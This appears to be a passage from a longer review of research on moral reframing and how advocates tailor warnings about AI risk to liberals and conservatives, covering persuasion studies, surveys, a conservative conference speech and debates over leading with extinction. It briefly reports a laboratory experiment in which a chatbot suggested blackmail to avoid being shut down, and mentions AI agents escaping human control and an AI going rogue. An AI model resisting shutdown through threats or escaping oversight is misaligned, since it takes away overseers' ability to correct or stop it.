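The research builds on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five groups: care and protection from harm, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. American liberals tend to care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) suspected that environmentalists had been appealing to liberals' moral concerns whatever the audience. Their assistants rated 51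 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment, and harm was the most prominent moral theme in both.

They then randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three articles. One described the destruction of nature and the need to protect it, one described contamination and the need to clean it up, and one was a history of neckties. Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.60 points higher on environmental concern than those who read about destruction, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals scored about the same whatever they read. Among people who read about contamination, the difference between liberals and conservatives was no longer significant.

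The two environmental articles differed in more than their moral values, though. One came with a picture of a person drinking dirty water and the other with a picture of a barren coral reef, and dirty water may simply alarm more people. The "conservatives" were also not very conservative. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), the average participant scored 3.06, and the researchers estimated the conservative result at one standard deviation above that:

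3.06 + 1.32 = 4.38

That is barely to the right of the scale's midpoint, so the experiment says little about committed conservatives.

In a second paper with Willer, *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg (2015) tried the method on liberals. The 306 volunteers each read one of two articles in favour of high military spending. One argued that the military helps disadvantaged people overcome poverty and inequality, and the other that it unites the nation and keeps it great. Liberals who read the inequality article supported the spending more than those who read the patriotic one, by 0.52 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.86). They were also more likely to see the military as a force for fairness, which seems to explain much of the difference. But nobody read an unrelated article for comparison, so the patriotic article may have lowered liberals' support rather than the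 inequality article raising it.

Few people appeal to their audience's values without prompting. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered those who succeeded a chance to win $50. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 74% appealed to liberal ones and 34% contradicted conservative values. Conservatives who wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language did no better.

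Later evidence is less encouraging. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Voit and colleagues repeated a related environmental experiment in 2026 after registering their plan. In both studies, liberals and conservatives remained divided over the environment even when the appeals drew on conservative values. Earlier experiments by other researchers found an effect only among conservatives, and not consistently, though the messages were just one sentence long.

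The small size of the original studies may be part of the problem. In the military experiment, the standard error for liberals was 0.17 points, so an estimate had to reach about 0.33 points (1.96 × 0.17) to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2 points, the experiment would usually have missed it, and any significant result would have exaggerated it. Moral reframing may still work, but advocates shouldn't expect effects as large as those in the early papers.

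The AI message tests in the previous section varied the danger, the evidence or the emotion, but not the moral value, so they can't show whether moral reframing works for AI risk. A direct test would give two groups of liberals the same account of AI agents escaping human control, with a different moral objection in each version. The objection in one would be that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives without asking, and in the other that those companies are betraying their country. A third group would read something unrelated.

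### How values relate to views on AI

Fitting a message to people's values also requires knowing how those values relate to AI, and the obvious guesses can be wrong. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. They measured four values:

- individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society
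- egalitarianism, the wish for more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power
- aversion to risk in everyday life
- scepticism about technology

The researchers used a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships at once. In this model, people's values and backgrounds affect how much benefit they expect from AI, and all three affect their support for using AI, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it. The researchers chose the direction of each link beforehand, so the results can't confirm that values shape opinions rather than the reverse.

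Egalitarians and risk-averse people usually distrust new technologies, but in this survey both groups were more supportive of using AI, as were individualists. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have seen automated systems as a check on human hierarchies. Egalitarians even tended to be more supportive of AI weapons.

Expecting to benefit from AI made people much keener to use it but had little to do with whether they wanted it regulated. Values mattered more to support for regulation. Adding the four values to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 8% to 20% for government regulation, and from 9% to 24% for careful management. The paper singles out individualism and political orientation, which reflect what people think of regulation in general. Conservatives were less keen than liberals on both using AI and regulating it.

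An advocate who persuades a conservative that AI is bad may therefore gain little support for a law. This fits the 2024 experiment in which an article about AI's risks reduced support for the technology far more than it increased demand for regulation. Liberals are more open to regulation to begin with. But the egalitarian result may well be out of date, since the survey took place before ChatGPT and before many people connected AI with billionaires.

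### Five quotations without their authors

In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans about quotes from well-known people without revealing who had said them. They conducted the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws.

| Speaker (hidden from voters) | Main point | Agreed |
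|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must use moral judgement and respect justice, solidarity and life | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life enormously | 38% |
| David Sacks | The country should cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

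The Pope's statement probably did best partly because few people would say that engineers should ignore justice. Hawley's accusation is much harsher, so its 44% is more impressive. Many of Bernie Sanders's supporters could also accept this Republican's attack on the rich if they didn't know who had made it. Andreessen's claim divided voters almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing, which suggests that moral language doesn't help a message when the audience rejects its moral.

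These percentages cover voters of all parties, and none of the statements mentions extinction. The test also leaves out who is speaking, which matters in real politics because people normally know when they are listening to a pope or a senator.

### A speech to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller fitted his message about AI risk to his audience in a speech at the National Conservatism conference in September 2025. Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, puts the chance that superintelligence would cause extinction well above 50%. But he had found that many people seemed unconcerned about extinction because it felt speculative or distant, so he covered extinction briefly and then described what superintelligence would ruin even if humanity survived.

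| Subject | What Miller told conservatives |
|---|---|
| Education | AI tutors would teach children secular, left-wing values |
| Work | AI systems would take jobs like immigrants who never assimilate, and husbands would stop being breadwinners |
| Marriage | Artificial partners would make real ones seem unworthy |
| Religion | AI developers want to summon a false god |

He called for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development and a campaign to shame anyone building it as traitors to the nation and apostates from the faith, terms that appeal to loyalty and purity. He also used the religion comparison, calling the developers' outlook a millenarian cult. He included rationalists in that cult, although their community had developed much of the extinction argument he had just presented.

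When Miller published the text online for people in AI safety, a reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and said it was manipulative to talk as if he did if he didn't. Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now agnostic. He said he did not object to modest genetic selection, but thought transhumanism had turned into contempt for humanity as it is. So he could defend part of what he had said, but his listeners may have believed he shared more of their faith than he did.

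Another reader doubted the claim that the big AI companies want people's closest relationships to be with machines. That seemed true of one or two companies, but several others had trained their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play. Miller had also said that people who know more about AI are generally more likely to expect doom, and when challenged he narrowed this to people who know more about AI risk and safety. Speakers who choose their claims to move a particular audience can easily make inaccurate claims like these.

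The most important objection concerning liberals was that they could hear the speech too, since its text and a video are public. A liberal who learns that conservatives hate AI because they see it as a left-wing, globalist project might support it for that reason. Miller answered that he wanted each group to have its own reasons for concern, and that he would talk to liberals about economic inequality, such as the gap between future AI trillionaires and people without work.

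Inequality is a sensible topic for messages to liberals. It was the danger most clearly linked to ideology in the Clearer Thinking study, although Seismic's respondents as a whole found messages about it unconvincing. But choosing that topic doesn't answer the objection, which was to Miller's attacks on liberals, not his concern for work and marriage. One reader suggested telling conservatives that even liberals now worry about what chatbots do to human relationships. That wording still appeals to the value of marriage, and a liberal could overhear it without feeling insulted. A speech to liberals about inequality would need the same care, because the speaker could easily blame Republicans for the trillionaires.

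Miller thought the speech went well. He reported good questions afterwards and interest from conservative media, but nobody measured whether the audience changed its mind.

### Does the messenger matter?

Advocates increasingly look for other people to deliver their warning. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, says the movement should recruit "regular people" to speak in their own communities. The article describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Janet Oganah, a creator in a fellowship that trains people to make videos about AI, reaches a different audience. About 70% are women, many from the African diaspora, and she mostly talks about AI and work.

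Popular messengers can increase a warning's reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that the group paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow received 1.8 million. These figures don't show whether viewers were persuaded, and Hank Green, who presented the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

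Outside messengers are also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about people burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

Toscano and Stone tested something close to a messenger effect. They randomly varied a hypothetical congressional candidate's party and position on AI, then asked people whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Harris voters strongly favoured Democrats who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Trump voters strongly favoured Republicans who would do the same. In the 17 most Republican states, voters on both sides turned against Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws. Voters evidently don't need a politician from the other party to tell them regulating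 AI is acceptable. But the experiment measured opinions of the candidates, not of AI, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote.

A message's effect may also depend on who delivers it. Feinberg and Willer suggested that an appeal to purity might work on conservatives because it makes them think the writer is a fellow conservative. If so, the same words could fail when they come from a known liberal.

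### Three strategies

Advocates disagree most about whether to lead with extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people already feel the effects of AI on jobs, children and surveillance, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. He thinks these problems have one cause, which is that a few unaccountable investors and executives hold enormous power. Sherman's main fear is extinction, but he thinks advocates must approach the subject by "side roads".

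*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports this view by comparing support for two campaigns. A London protest about extinction in February 2026 attracted about 300 people, which its organisers called a major step forward. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the developers lost the project. One commenter on the post considered extinction risk massively overblown and said they would never join a movement devoted solely to it, but would join one about visible harms. They thought most people on left-wing social media felt the same. This is one person's impression, but it describes the liberals this strategy is meant to win over.

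Nate Soares takes the opposite position in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so people who act ashamed to mention extinction teach others to dismiss it. He describes a dinner where advocates cautiously told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

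Soares also thinks weak proposals arouse suspicion. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He asks why supporters who believed everyone might die would want paperwork. He thinks politicians who heard such a modest request concluded that companies were trying to keep out competitors. A friend who had helped write the bill thought instead that it might have passed if it had been slightly weaker. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

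His main evidence is the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. People who agree to endorse a book are a poor sample of the public, and MIRI published the essay partly to encourage preorders.

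ControlAI's campaign is better evidence that blunt warnings can work, at least with politicians. With a staff of three, it persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. But a politician who meets a campaigner in person has more time to hear the argument than someone scrolling past a video, so this success doesn't show that opening with extinction would work with the public.

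*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* proposes a third strategy. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the earth, then spends her spare time posting about housing policy, which leads people to doubt her warning. The essay acknowledges that AI safety has to be political because it needs laws and treaties, but argues that its public figures should keep quiet about all unrelated subjects, including immigration and feminism. It also recommends that organisations stay formally nonpartisan and cultivate supporters in both parties.

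This rule is clear for housing policy but less clear for jobs and children. A campaign against chatbots that harm teenagers concerns AI, but it might do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement could try to address everyone's concerns and end up dropping existential risk. He thinks advocates' main assets are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

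### Honesty

An advocate who really worries about jobs can honestly talk about them first, even if she fears something else more. But an advocate who cares only about extinction is being deceptive if she recruits people to fight a data centre over its water use and never tells them her real reason. If they found out, they would have good reason to feel used, and liberals who already suspect AI safety groups of hidden motives would feel vindicated.

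An advocate can start with jobs and bring up extinction later in the same conversation, as Engagious's script did. This can satisfy both Soares, who mostly objects to people who never mention extinction, and the other side, which mostly objects to people who talk only about extinction.

Blunt messages can also be dishonest. An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 10% shouldn't say that everyone will die, even if it sounds braver. She also shouldn't treat the conclusion as obvious when her audience has never heard the argument. Online video rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer about his video on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then reached 10 million views. He had found a detail in the research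 paper to justify the word, but a viewer who saw only the title would probably picture something much worse than a laboratory test.

### From near-term rules to catastrophic risk

Starting with familiar harms works only if it eventually leads to rules that reduce catastrophic risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl who had seen harmful material on Instagram. Public anger about her case helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which imposes much broader duties on internet platforms. The post argues that rules for AI could widen similarly, because independent testing and incident reporting are useful against both everyday and catastrophic harms, though it admits that this is unproven.

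The British case is encouraging, but its broader duties still applied to products that the public was using, whereas the worst AI risks may come from a model that a company is testing internally. An age limit for chatbots wouldn't affect such a model. A local ban on data centres may also just move the computers elsewhere.

California offers mixed evidence on whether concern about other AI harms helps pass laws on catastrophic risks. In 2024 the state enacted laws on deepfakes, but the governor still vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. In 2025 the state passed a law on companion chatbots and another requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Concern about chatbots may have helped the second law pass, but lawmakers had also spent a year revising the vetoed bill.

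Advocates may not need to start with familiar harms to get voters to care about less familiar ones. Toscano and Stone asked when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. They found 70% support when an AI persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% when it gives instructions to a terrorist, and 69% when it goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, but only 43% when it gives incorrect help with schoolwork. People seem to care about how bad the harm is, and less about how familiar it is than the strategy assumes. But fines come after the damage, so no one could collect them after human extinction. The survey doesn't show whether the same people would support stopping a company before anything had gone wrong.

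### Tying the issue to one party

Messages about corporate power carry the greatest partisan risk. They suit liberals, and Sanders has used them for decades, so a movement that leads with them may come to look like part of the progressive left. That outcome is not inevitable, since Hawley's statement shows that a Republican can make the same complaint. In 2026, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Sanders all endorsed a declaration that called for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed it. Messages about harm to children carry less risk, since large majorities in both parties want companies to pay for that harm.

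Extinction isn't inherently a partisan issue, and equal shares of the left and right think AI will almost certainly cause it. But President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, so even a plain statement about extinction now contradicts the leader of one party, whether or not the speaker intends it. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes the same problem with climate change, which opponents presented as a left-wing cause despite its universal message about saving the planet. Advocates who stay out of other disputes give opponents less material, but they can't stop opponents from trying to present AI risk as partisan.

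One reader of that essay thought its caution had already done harm, because people worried about AI had kept away from the left, failed to learn its suspicion of corporations, and gone to work for the companies now racing to build superintelligence. The essay's author replied that much of the left still regards AI as a scam, and that Republicans such as Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida have expressed serious concern. Liberal voters are now more worried about AI than the author suggests, which makes an alliance with them more attractive. But Republicans will hold the presidency until at least January 2029, and an advocate who expects superintelligence before then needs some Republicans to listen.
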